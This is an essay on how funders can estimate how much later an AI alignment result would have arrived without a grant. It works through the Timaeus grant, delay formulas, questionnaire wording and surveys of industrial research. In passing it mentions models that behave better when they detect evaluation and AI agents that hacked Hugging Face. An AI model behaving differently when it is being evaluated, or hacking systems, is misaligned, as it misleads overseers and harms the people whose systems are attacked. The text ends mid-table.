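# Asking researchers and funders how much later an alignment result would have arrived

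## What a counterfactual delay estimate is

Counterfactual delay is how much later something would have happened without a particular cause. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, use it to judge what a grant achieved. Suppose a team publishes a safety method in March that it could not have published without its grant, and another team would otherwise have published much the same method in September. The grant then brought the method forward by six months. Nobody can observe the September publication, so the six months are a judgement, usually made by somebody close to the work: the researcher who received the grant, the person who gave it, or an employee of the AI company that later used the result.

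Outside the companies, a handful of philanthropies pay for much of this research. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety as a whole at about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

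### The Timaeus grant

Manifund, a much smaller funder, gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who each decide where their money goes. In August 2023 four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month test of developmental interpretability, a proposal to understand neural networks by studying the abrupt changes they go through in training. The team became Timaeus, a research organisation.

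Jesse Richardson of Manifund reviewed the grant in 2025 in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. He had recently joined the staff, had not made the grant, and described his views as low-confidence. He quotes Hoogland as saying that the grant was the team's first research funding and let them start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". Richardson thinks that the larger sums that followed would probably have come anyway, and that Manifund helped bring Timaeus into existence "several months sooner".

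The two remarks are compatible, even though the grantee claims credit and the funder's side plays it down. If the later money was coming anyway, the regrant's effect was to let the work start earlier. The dates give a rough estimate of how much earlier. Manifund (2026) places its own money in August 2023 and the next large grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), "later in the fall". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with the same main donor. If the team had waited for this money, it would have started perhaps three months later.

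The three-month estimate assumes that the work would have waited for the SFF money and that the money would have come on the same date without the regrant. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public backing played a significant role in winning the SFF grant, and Manifund thinks that its regrantors' public comments probably helped. If they are right, the SFF grant would have been later or smaller without the regrant, and three months is too short. Other facts suggest a shorter delay. According to the application on Manifund's site, the team had secured no other funding but had already sent similar requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Timaeus's launch announcement says the team had been planning the organisation since June, so it might have begun part of the work unpaid. SFF could also pay some applicants before a round closed, and it made an early grant of $20,000 to the organisers of a summit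 on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the project. Hoogland's team had run such a summit that year.

### The definition

Call the thing imagined away the antecedent, and the dated event under study the outcome. Write T(with) for the date of the outcome in the history that took place, and T(without) for its date in a history that lacks the antecedent but is otherwise as similar as possible. The counterfactual delay D is then

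D = T(without) − T(with).

For Timaeus, with Manifund's money as the antecedent and the start of the project as the outcome, T(with) is August 2023. If T(without) is November 2023, D is three months. (A different antecedent, such as all philanthropic funding, or a different outcome, such as the first paper, would give a different D.)

D is zero when somebody else would have done the same thing at the same time. It can be negative, since a grant may tie a team to a plan that it would otherwise have dropped for a faster one. If the outcome would never have happened otherwise, D has no finite value. Because T(without) is uncertain, a full answer is a probability distribution rather than a single number. A respondent might give an even chance that D is under four months, a nine in ten chance that it is under two years, and a one in ten chance that the outcome would never have happened. The median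 is then four months, but the average is infinite because of the chance of "never". This is a good reason to state that chance separately and to be wary of any "average delay".

### Why ask how much later

People more often ask whether a grant's result would have happened without it. For most research the answer is "yes, eventually". Other groups read the same papers, companies employ their own alignment researchers, and better models and tools make many experiments easier each year. Timaeus took much the same view of its own field in its launch announcement. It expected academic scientists to turn to alignment anyway as the risks of AI grew more visible, but left open when they would start and what they would work on.

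A yes-or-no question about whether a result would have arrived anyway leaves out most of what a funder wants to know. The answer is "yes" whether the result would have come a week later or ten years later, and in both cases the grant gets no credit. A "no" gives the grant too much credit, because it counts everything that followed, forever. On this scale, Richardson's "probably regardless" would make the Timaeus regrant almost worthless. His "several months sooner" describes the same history but credits the grant with a definite, limited achievement.

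Manifund's later accounting for the grant leaves out delay in a different way. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund attributed 20% of that grant, $32 million, to Timaeus and divided it by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023, which gave a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 stake had become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $52 million of the money as conditional on hiring and computing needs, and counting only the remaining $108 million would reduce the return to 36-fold. The larger problem with using the multiple to measure what the regrant changed is that the calculation omits D. If Timaeus had started three months later without Manifund's regrant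 and otherwise grown as it did, nearly all of the later funding would still have followed. Manifund presents the multiple as what an early investor would have earned, and it may be a sensible way to reward donors who spot good projects first, but it cannot replace an estimate of delay.

In some cases it is still better to ask whether a result would have arrived at all than how much later. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026, now more than ever* (2026) reports that Long founded a research organisation, Eleos AI, a year later. Someone who takes a job elsewhere may never return to the work, so an estimate for this case should put a large part of the probability on "never", which a median delay in months would not show.

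### From months to value

What a grant is worth through speed depends on two things, how long the delay would have been and how much good the result does in each month that it exists. If b(t) is the benefit in month t, the value V is the sum of b(t) over all the months from T(with) to T(without). When the benefit is the same every month, this reduces to

V = b × D.

In an invented case, a $143,200 grant paid for a method worth $100,000 a month to its users. If D is three weeks, the grant bought about $70,000 of benefit, or about half its cost. If D is seven months, it bought $700,000, nearly five times its cost. A tenfold error in D therefore produces a tenfold error in value, which here is enough to make a losing grant look like a success. Hoogland's "months" and Richardson's "several months" would each cover anything from two months to nine, so even when two people use the same words, the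 values they imply could differ by a factor of more than four.

The monthly benefit is rarely constant. A result may do little good until companies are ready to use it, and none once something better replaces it. Because the benefit ends then, V is finite even when D is infinite. Sometimes the benefit depends on a deadline. Manifund cites a forecast called *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that helping a safety project to start three months earlier is "really valuable". But starting a project three months earlier in 2023 is worth that much only if the project is still three months ahead of where it would have been at the critical moment, and a later wait for staff or computing power can easily erase the gain. If the gain lasts, it may be worth far more than three average months.

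Before a grant is made, the same reasoning applies to probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, in a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares spending an extra dollar on research now with saving it and spending it a year later. By the end of the second year, the total amount of research is the same either way. Spending now forgoes a year's interest but adds a small chance, a, that the solution arrives within the first year, a year sooner than it otherwise would. For example, a grant with a 5% chance of bringing a solution forward by twelve months has an expected D of 0.6 months, although in nineteen cases out of twenty it gains no time. If a funder asks about delay only where a project succeeded, the answers will leave out those nineteen cases.

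### Who can answer, and what each can see

A grantee knows its own alternatives. Hoogland could say which other applications were pending in the summer of 2023, how long the team could have worked without pay, and whether its members had other offers. He knew much less about the funders' deliberations, so his statement about the later SFF money is an inference. A grantee also usually cannot see a rival group's unpublished work.

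The grantmaker sees the other applicants and, in part, the other funders. At SFF, for example, each adviser enters the value of giving further money to each applicant, and software calculates how the money would be allocated under many different divisions of the advisers' influence. In the 2023 round, SFF also took Lightspeed's decisions as an input to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both. People with access to records like these can tell how close an applicant came to getting money from another source.

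They still have to guess how other funders would have reacted to a gap. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. If funders do behave this way, removing one early grant could delay a project for a long time. An early public grant can also attract other funders. For example, Gavin Leech received $5,000 from Open Philanthropy for a review of AI safety research after Matt Putz came across the proposal in a Manifund forum post. Manifund also concedes that networks, geography and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see.

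Lab staff, the employees of the company that adopted the result, know what the company had planned to do without it. In Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a 2023 round-up of grants, the regrantor Tristan Hume explains why he supported Apollo Research, a new organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He writes that two of its people had published work that "significantly contributed" to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Hume works on interpretability at Anthropic, so he was in a position to know. But he doesn't estimate how much longer Anthropic would have taken without that work. It might have found the same things a month later or two years later, and only somebody who knew its research plans could say which was more likely. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO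 on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Redwood Research, a safety organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $36 million in November 2025, as one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Similarly, OpenAI's staff would know whom else they could have called, and how soon.

One person can hold several of these positions. Evan Hubinger was the main regrantor behind the Timaeus grant. He had earlier mentored Hoogland and later advised Timaeus, and Manifund lists him as a safety researcher at Anthropic. Manifund also says that many of its best regrantors have been lab employees. People who hold several positions can know more of the relevant facts, but they may also have more than one reason to want a particular answer.

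### The history that never resolves

Someone who estimates a counterfactual delay learns T(with), the date the result arrived, but never learns the date it would otherwise have arrived. Unlike election forecasters, respondents therefore do not find out when they are wrong, and a funder cannot tell from the outcome alone which respondents to trust.

Better records help up to a point. The date of SFF's grant to Timaeus is public, but SFF made its decision after Manifund had publicly backed the team. A funder could ask SFF's advisers whether they had read the regrantors' comments, and whether they had rated the application highly before Manifund's money arrived. It could also ask Hoogland's colleagues what they would have lived on that autumn without Manifund's money. The answers might show that a delay of two months is more plausible than one of nine. But anyone making the estimate, including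 the advisers themselves, would still have to judge what the advisers would have done with an application from a team that nobody had yet funded.

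## Wording the question

A question about how much later a result would have arrived has to specify four things: the hypothetical change, the outcome, how other funders and teams react, and the form of the answer. If it leaves one of them open, each respondent will decide it privately, and two people who agree on all the facts can give answers that are years apart.

Take an invented project. In January 2025 a philanthropy gives three researchers $250,000 to develop a test that shows whether an AI model behaves better when it can tell that somebody is evaluating it. They publish a working test in January 2026. A second philanthropy had received the same proposal and would have paid for it in May 2025, four months later. A university group, which also depends on philanthropic grants, was working on the problem and would have published an equally good test in January 2027. If neither group had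 existed, staff at an AI company would have produced one in January 2030. (In a real case these dates would all be guesses.)

### The antecedent

The delay grows as the respondent imagines more away.

| Antecedent | Who produces the test instead | When | Research delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one grant | The same team, with the second philanthropy's money | May 2026 | 4 months |
| The team | The university group | January 2027 | 12 months |
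| All philanthropic funding of alignment research from January 2025 | Staff at an AI company | January 2030 | 48 months |

Each row removes whoever filled the gap in the row above. If a funder asks how much later the test would have arrived "without philanthropic support", the grantee may think of losing a single grant and answer four months, while the grantmaker thinks of losing philanthropic support across the whole field and answers four years. Their answers differ only because they interpreted the question differently.

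The delays from removing each team separately also don't add up to the delay from removing all of them. Removing only the university group doesn't delay the test, because the three researchers still publish in January 2026. Removing only the three researchers delays it by 12 months. A philanthropy that had paid for both groups and asked about each in turn would be told "12 months" and "zero", although its grants had together brought the test forward by 48 months. When two projects each supply something essential, the sum is too high instead. If one team writes the test and another builds the only models on which anyone can check it, removing either team causes the whole delay, so adding the two answers counts the same months twice.

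A wide antecedent also needs a starting date. If philanthropic money had stopped in January 2025, AI companies would still have employed people who had trained on earlier grants, and everyone could still have read the earlier papers. If the money had never existed, the companies would have lacked some of those people, and some of the papers would not have been written. To answer that second version, the respondent would have to imagine different careers for many of the people involved, which is much harder than imagining what one team would have done for four months.

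The answer also depends on why the funder didn't make the grant. It might have turned the proposal down, never seen it, or had no money left. If Manifund's regrantors had publicly rejected the Timaeus application in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have read that as a warning and given less, or nothing. If the regrantors had run out of money, other funders would have learned nothing about the team from their silence. Running out of money is usually the best reason to give in the question, because it removes the grant without adding a bad review.

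The funding that respondents are asked to imagine missing should depend on the decision their answers will inform. A grantmaker who wants to know whether a grant was worth making should ask about that grant. A donor choosing between alignment research and another cause needs to know what a large part of alignment funding achieves, and should ask about that. A philanthropy that may have to cut its alignment budget by a tenth should name the projects it would drop and ask about them together.

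### How everyone else reacts

In the invented case, the grant brought the result forward by four months rather than 12 because the second philanthropy would have stepped in without it. A respondent who holds every other funder's behaviour fixed would exclude that money and answer 12 months, based on when the university group would have got the result. The question has to ask a funder looking back on its own grant to include the second philanthropy's reaction, since that is part of what would have happened. It should also state that other people act on what they knew at the time. They wouldn't have known that a useful test was about to go missing, so they would have had no special reason to hurry.

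The answer also depends on what the researchers would have done without the funding. If philanthropic funding had stopped in January 2025, some grantees would have found work at AI companies, and a company that had hired two of them might have produced the test in January 2028 instead of January 2030. A respondent who assumes they would have joined the company will answer 24 months, while one who assumes they would have left the field will answer 48. The natural approach is to tell respondents to assume that the researchers would have taken the jobs they most probably would have, and to ask what those jobs are.

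The grant money raises a similar problem, because a funder that rejects one proposal normally funds another. The delay shrinks if the next applicant was working on the same test. Otherwise it stays the same, but a different project gets funded. The value of that project is a separate question, and mixing it into the estimate of delay makes both harder to answer. Saying in the question that the funder had run out of money avoids this problem too.

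### Research delay and adoption delay

The outcome must be an event with a date, and the question must say what would count as the same event if the team had received less money. Somebody who counts only the team's own technique will give a longer delay than somebody who counts any technique that does the same job. A funder who wants safer models cares about what the result can do, so the definition should describe that. If the result is a test for models trained to behave better under evaluation, for example, the definition could require that an outside team can run the test and that it catches at least 80% of such models. A minimum standard also covers the possibility that, with less money, the team would have finished on time but produced something weaker.

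Publication and use are different outcomes, and their delays can differ a great deal. Let L be the first month in which an AI company could use the method if it already existed. The company may need to write software first, or finish training a model. It starts to use the method in month L or in the month when the method becomes ready, whichever is later. The adoption delay is therefore

A = max(T(without), L) − max(T(with), L),

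where "max" means the later of the two dates.

If we count months from January 2026, when the three researchers published, T(with) is 0. We also assume that the company could not have run the test on its largest models before October 2026, so L is 9. With the team as the antecedent, T(without) is 12. The company actually adopts the test in month 9 but would have adopted it in month 12 without the team, so a research delay of 12 months becomes an adoption delay of 3. With the single grant as the antecedent, the research delay of four months causes no adoption delay, because the test would have been ready in month 4 and the company would still have adopted it in month 9. With all philanthropic funding as the antecedent, a research delay of 48 months becomes an adoption delay of 39.

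If nobody is sure of L, the respondent can spread the estimate over several values. Suppose L is equally likely to be month 0, 9 or 15. The team's adoption delay is then 12, 3 or 0 months, which averages 5 months.

The formula assumes that the company's preparations don't depend on the method, but often they do. If the company only began to write its software after reading the paper, and needed nine months for it, publishing the paper a year later would have delayed both the software and its adoption by the full year. Lab staff can usually tell from records whether the work had begun before the paper came out.

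Release dates can lengthen a delay. Suppose that the company releases models in October 2026 and April 2027. A test that is ready three months late, in January 2027, misses the October release, so the first released model that has passed it arrives six months late. Even a one-week delay can become six months if a release falls within that week. The question should therefore say whether "use" means the first internal trial or the first released model.

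Grantees seldom know L, so it is better to ask them and lab staff for the dates each group knows, and subtract afterwards, than to ask both groups for "the adoption delay".

### The form of the answer

A specific number of months is more useful than "several months", as in the Timaeus grant, but respondents may count from different starting points. A grantee who says "six months later" may mean six months after the grant or six months after the actual publication date. Asking for the calendar date when the result would have arrived avoids this ambiguity.

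The question should ask for three dates, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. The respondent should think there is a 10% chance that the outcome would have come by the first date, a 50% chance by the second, and a 90% chance by the third. The second date is the median, and the other two are the ends of an 80% range.

The question needs a separate box for the chance that the outcome would never have happened. Otherwise some respondents will make their late date later to account for that possibility, and others will ignore it. "Never" also needs a cut-off, because few people can sensibly predict the far future of a technology that changes this fast. Ten years after the real publication date is a reasonable choice.

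The question must then say whether the three dates include the "never" cases. Imagine ten equally likely histories. In two of them nobody ever produces the test. In the other eight the delays are 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 36 months. Among those eight the median is 10 months. Among all ten it is 14. Both figures are correct, and a funder that doesn't know which one it has been given may be off by nearly half. The easier version for most people is to give the chance of "never" first, and then the dates on the supposition that the test does arrive. (Answers that differ mainly in the chance of "never" are awkward to pool.)

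### What American manufacturers said about academic research

In the 1980s Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, put a question of this kind to large American companies. His study, *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991), used a random sample of 76 firms from seven manufacturing industries. Top research executives, often with help from staff, looked at the new products and processes their firms had brought to market between 1975 and 1985. They estimated what share the firm could not have developed "without substantial delay" in the absence of academic research from the preceding 15 years.

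The average across the industries was 11% of new products and 9% of new processes. Drug companies gave the highest figures, 27% and 29%, and oil companies the lowest, 1% for each. The firms put another 8% of products and 6% of processes in a weaker category, where academic research had helped very substantially but was not indispensable.

A footnote defines "substantial delay" as a year or more. For the innovations that met this standard, the firms estimated that introduction would have taken at least nine years longer on average. Mansfield thought such estimates subject to large errors and used eight years, to be cautious, in calculating what society had earned from academic research. The calculation imagines that all academic research stops for good, that nobody does the same work elsewhere, and that other research carries on unchanged. One year's academic research costs C. It leads to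 new products and processes seven years later, which was the average lag that the firms reported. These bring a benefit of X in each of the next eight years, after which the world would have had them anyway. The rate of return is the interest rate i at which benefits and costs balance:

X × [1/(1+i)⁷ + 1/(1+i)⁸ + … + 1/(1+i)¹⁴] = C.

Mansfield's figures for X and C give i = 28%. The calculation has the same structure as V = b × D, but it discounts benefits that arrive late.

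Mansfield says that the findings "change relatively little" if the delay is much shorter, for example three years. Solving the equation again with the same ratio of X to C gives a return of about 20% for a three-year delay, about 5% for a one-year delay, and still only about 30% if the innovations would never have arrived otherwise. At discount rates this high, the return depends much more on whether the delay was one year or three than on whether it was eight years or forever. Estimates of the delay for alignment grants often fall between one and three years.

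The nine years describe only the innovations that the executives had already picked out because the delay would have been long, so they are not the typical delay. If the other 89% of products would have arrived on time, the average over all products is 0.11 × 9, or about one year. That is probably too low, since some of the others would have been late as well. When he estimated the return, Mansfield counted half of the innovations in the weaker category as if they had the same long delay. On that assumption, the average for products rises to 0.15 × 9, or about 16 months.

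The executives were also imagining a world without any recent academic research, so their answers are little help in predicting what would happen if a government spent slightly less on it. Mansfield calls this "a polar extreme" and warns that the 28% is the return on the whole investment, not on an extra dollar. The George H. W. Bush administration nevertheless used the figure to help justify a $1 billion increase in funding for basic research.

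A committee of the House of Representatives asked the Congressional Budget Office to assess Mansfield's estimate. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, answered that it supports academic research as a whole but is "not very useful" for decisions about small changes in the budget. The academics whose work companies use most already receive a large share of the money, so a small cut is more likely to take a grant from an unknown researcher just starting out. Likewise, in alignment, if all the grants in a field together brought a method forward by four years, it doesn't follow that the last tenth of the money brought it forward by a tenth of that time, or at all.

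Webre also doubted the wording, because research is notoriously hard to time and whether a product would have taken an extra year is "very subjective." A slightly different definition might have brought the results much closer to those of earlier surveys. One of these, which Mansfield cites, found that about 7% of innovations rested on inventions conceived at universities. That survey covered where inventions came from, whereas Mansfield asked what the firm could not have done without. Webre thought Mansfield's approach was closer to the way the economy works. His question is plainly the better one for a funder interested in delay, though the answers are too subjective to treat as precise.

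Mansfield later gathered similar data from 77 major firms for 1986 to 1994, in a paper also called *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998). According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki for academic papers, the share that depended on academic research was again above 10%, and the lag between research and market had become significantly shorter. So the 11% was not peculiar to one decade. But a second survey with much the same question can't show whether the executives were right about what would have happened without the academic research.

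The nine-year delay should not be applied to alignment research. Mansfield attributes it largely to a lack of incentive. Academic findings often seemed of little direct use to firms, and when they did seem useful, a firm often had no effective way to keep the benefits for itself. AI companies often have a stronger incentive. A method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell, so the wait for such a method would probably be much shorter. Mansfield's explanation fits better when a result has no commercial use, such as a test that mostly gives a company reasons to postpone a release.

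### What small firms said about their awards

Surveys of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme under which US federal agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms, provide a narrower precedent. Phase I awards pay for feasibility studies, and Phase II awards pay for the main research and development. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program* (2008) presents the results of an evaluation requested by Congress.

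In 2005 the council surveyed firms about Phase II awards made from 1992 to 2001. It asked for the respondent's opinion on this question: "in the absence of this SBIR award, would your company have undertaken this project?" The council put almost the same question to the lead researchers on Phase I awards that had not led to Phase II. A 2014 survey of Phase II projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, repeated the question, and the National Academies' *SBIR/STTR at the National Institutes of Health* (2015) reports the results.

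| Answer | Phase II, five agencies, 2005 | Phase I only, five agencies, 2005 | Phase II, NIH, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Probably yes | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| Uncertain | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Probably not | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Definitely not | 38% | 16% | 34% |
| Respondents | 1,308 | 1,366 | 179 |

The antecedent is clear and narrow, since it concerns a single award. The outcome is also narrow, since it covers only what this company would have done. A firm could answer "definitely not" even if a competitor would have developed the same technology a year later. The question also sets no time limit, so "probably not" could mean "not that year" or "not ever".

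Firms that answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" in the Phase II survey were then asked for their best estimate of the delay, given as a number of months after the words "The start of this project would have been delayed about". The National Research Council reports that the average among these 170 firms was 12 months. Some delay was expected by 62% of them, a delay of at least 12 months by 47%, and at least 24 months by 26%.

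The 12-month average must include the firms that expected no delay. The firms that expected a delay would average about 14 months even if every firm in the 24-month group had said exactly 24, every other firm in the 12-month group had said exactly 12, and the rest had said close to zero. If the 12-month average covers all 170 firms, those that expected a delay put it at about 19 months on average.

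The other 87% of respondents answered "uncertain", "probably not" or "definitely not", so they never saw the item. The council therefore has estimates of delay only for the projects that needed the award least. Mansfield has the opposite gap, with estimates only for innovations that would have come at least a year late. These two filters could by themselves produce much of the difference between Mansfield's nine years and the council's 12 months, so the figures don't show that academic research matters nine times as much as an SBIR award.

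Even for the 170 firms, 12 months understates how much later the results would have come, because it covers only the delay to the start of the project. Of these firms, 71% said the work would also have taken longer once it had begun, and 54% expected a narrower project. A funder who cares about the result should ask when the team would have finished and what work it would have completed.

The Phase I survey offered a middle option for people who would probably have done the research, but differently. It was chosen by 16% of all respondents, who make up most of the 23% in the table. Among those 218 people, the National Research Council found that 75% would have reduced the scope, 51% would have finished more slowly and 5% faster. The other 44% ticked nothing about speed. The middle option may have drawn in some people who would otherwise have said "probably not", which would help explain why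 "yes" was twice as common as in the Phase II survey. But the respondents and projects also differed, so the figures can't show how much the wording contributed. Some respondents will skip a tick-box about speed if the form lets them, and even a completed one doesn't show how much earlier or later the work would have finished.

In the 2014 survey, only 12 respondents passed the filter and reached the questions about timing. The National Academies report that 75% of them, or nine people, expected a substantial delay. Nine people saying that the delay would have been substantial is not enough to estimate a typical delay.

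Answers also varied by agency, although the wording stayed the same. *Employment Growth from Public Support of Innovation in Small Firms* (Link and Scott, 2012) breaks down the 2005 replies for a random sample of Phase II projects. Of 111 projects at NASA, 20 would definitely or probably have gone ahead without the award. At the Department of Energy it was 4 of 114, so a programme-wide average would mislead a funder about either agency.

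The replies also come from a selected group. They cover 42% of the Phase II projects that the surveyors could reach, and the National Research Council notes that successful firms were more likely to respond and failed firms were hard to find. Alignment grantees differ from these firms. Few have sales or investors to fall back on, so more of them might say their own team would have dropped the project. But they also tend to publish their findings and work on problems that other groups study, so "we would not have done it" is an even poorer guide to whether somebody else would have.

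### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below uses the invented project. Every respondent should see every item about dates, however likely they think "never" is, so that the form doesn't repeat the SBIR filter. Grantees and grantmakers can skip item 5, which is for lab staff. Anyone may answer "I don't know" and give a reason.

The form opens with instructions. *Suppose that in January 2025 the philanthropy had no money left, and so made no decision on this proposal. Everybody else acts on what they knew at the time. "The test" means any published method, using any technique, that an outside team can run and that catches at least 80% of models trained to behave better under evaluation.*

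*Where an item asks for dates, first give the chance, in per cent, that the event would not have happened before January 2036. Then suppose that it would have happened before then, and give three dates: one that it is equally likely to precede or follow, an early one with a one in ten chance that it would have come sooner, and a late one with a one in ten chance that it would have come later.*

1. **Other plans.** Which other funders had the proposal in January 2025, and when were they due to decide? What would each member of the team have lived on, and worked on, for the following six months?
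2. **The grant.** Without this grant, when would anyone, including this team, have published the test? Give the chance of "never" and three dates.
3. **The team.** Suppose instead that none of the three researchers had worked on this problem, and that each had taken the job they would most probably have taken otherwise. When would anyone have published the test? Give the chance of "never" and three dates, and name the groups you have in mind.
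4. **All philanthropic funding.** Suppose instead that all philanthropic funding of alignment research had stopped in January 2025, and that the researchers had taken whatever other work they could find, including at AI companies. When would anyone have published the test? Give the chance of "never" and three dates.
5. **Use by the company.** If the test had existed from the start, in which month could your company first have run it on its largest models? Had the necessary preparations begun before the team published? On what dates did the company release models in the following two years?
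6. **Evidence.** Which fact that somebody could still check would change your answer to item 2 or item 3 the most?

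## Using reference classes to anchor the estimate

Most people asked when a test or method would otherwise have appeared start with details of the project, such as who the rivals were, how hard the idea was, and what other funding the team would have had. They can instead start with a reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose delays give a first estimate. They then adjust the typical delay and its spread for whatever sets this project apart.

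Useful reference cases include discoveries that several teams made separately and projects that a funder rejected and then tracked. Where neither exists, some evaluators assume the same delay for every result. From past cases, evaluators can usually count how many results somebody else produced, but a funder needs to know the delay in months.

### From a count to a delay

Suppose that in every month there is the same chance, r, that somebody else would have produced the result. This is the replacement rate. The chance that nobody has done so after t months is (1 − r)ᵗ, which for a small r is very nearly

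P(D > t) = exp(−rt).

The mean delay is 1/r. The median is about 0.69/r, which is shorter because a few very long waits raise the mean.

The estimate of r is the number of replacements divided by the total time spent watching for them. A hypothetical funder refuses 20 proposals and watches each problem from the applicants' planned publication date. Other teams solve eight of the problems, after 14 months on average. The other 12 are still unsolved when the funder stops watching, after 19 months on average. The total is 8 × 14 + 12 × 19 = 340 project-months, so r is 8/340, or about 2.4% a month. The mean delay is 42.5 months and the median about 29. The delay has a one in ten chance of being under five months and the same chance of being over 98 months.

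If the funder averaged only the eight solved problems, it would get 14 months, a third of the model's figure, because it would leave out the 12 problems that were taking longest. The model's figure is still rough because only eight problems were solved, and an 80% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 26 to 73 months.

The example counts only other teams, so it estimates the delay from removing the team. To estimate the delay from removing a single grant, the funder would also have to count rejected applicants who finished their work with other funding.

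A constant rate is often wrong for AI. The rate can rise when cheaper computing lets more groups run an experiment, or when customers start to want a safety feature and companies put staff on it. If the rate starts at 2.4% a month and doubles every year, the median falls from 29 months to 17, and the late date falls from 98 months to 33. The rate can also start near zero, because a group that hasn't begun needs time to find money and run experiments, and it can fall later if researchers lose interest. In each case, the respondent can replace rt in the formula with the sum of the monthly rates up to month t.

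### Discoveries made more than once

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) dates them to between 1600 and 1950. Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If he was right, a grant can change only when a discovery is made.

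A list of multiples, discoveries that several people made independently, can't show how much later a result would have arrived, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. The list also depends on what counts as the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, and according to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked them for being vague about this.

Merton himself writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has yet identified well. He argues that if funders try to avoid duplication by paying only one team to work on a problem, the solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. A field with few funders, like alignment, could be in this position.

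Calculating the rate of independent discovery requires counting discoveries made only once as well. This is possible in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and normally deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publishing it. The deposit usually stays confidential until publication, so it shows when two teams had been working on the same protein without seeing each other's results. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of such research, Clancy reports that Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found more than one team working on 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey suggests a similar rate. Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about their current projects, and 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about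 2.5%.

Clancy turns these figures into a replacement rate. Suppose a project takes a year and there is a 2–3% chance that another team will publish it first. If that chance stays the same every year after the original team drops the idea, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years, and the median delay would be between 23 and 34 years. If the project takes two years, the same 2–3% is spread over both, so the yearly rate is half as high and the delay twice as long.

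These delays are probably far too long for a method that AI companies went on to use, because important problems attract more people. The group of similar proteins with the most deposits had almost 50 times as many as the typical group, and papers on proteins solved by more than one team received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance each year of being discovered by someone else, which reduces the median delay to between six and seven years. He adds that this applies only if others could have seen in advance that the idea was important, which matters a great deal for grants. If the idea looked unpromising until it worked, few people would have tried it, and the wait could still be decades.

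Replacement rates also vary too much for one average to describe them. If every discovery had the same rate and teams worked independently, the number of teams per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, and large groups of rediscoverers would be very rare. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with Merton's list and three newer collections. They found that multiple discoveries are not independent and follow a power law, so large groups are much more common than the Poisson model predicts.

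Wars have occasionally come close to showing what would have happened without a result, by keeping one group of scientists from seeing another's work. Clancy describes how, after the First World War began, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. It turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. So delays of decades do happen, even in a large field, but we can't tell from one case how often.

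None of these rates carries over directly to alignment. A protein is a well-defined target, so it is easy to tell when two teams have solved the same one. Alignment researchers choose vaguer problems, which makes exact duplicates less likely. But many of them read the same few papers and forum posts, so two teams are more likely to have the same idea in the same month.

### Projects that a funder refused

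Refused applications are the closest reference class for the question about a single grant, because they show what teams did when they didn't get the money. The US Advanced Technology Program (ATP) shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies. *Measuring Performance* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, followed up the "near winners" of ATP's first four competitions, from 1990 to 1993. Near winners were applicants whose proposals ranked among the best but did not receive an award.

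Of the 28 projects, 14 continued with money from elsewhere, and 13 of those fell behind the schedule in their proposals. GAO counted a project as continuing if it kept the same technical work, even if its scope or timing had changed. GAO reported how many projects were late but not by how many months, so its findings can anchor an estimate of the chance that a team would have stopped, but not of the length of the delay.

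Six other near winners won an ATP award in a later round. GAO left them out of its count because it wanted to know whether other funders would have funded the projects. A funder asking about a single grant should include them, because an applicant who succeeds in the next round loses only the time between rounds. With them included, 20 of 34 teams found funding.

Some projects survived refusal much better than others:

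| Near winners | Continued with other money |
|---|---|
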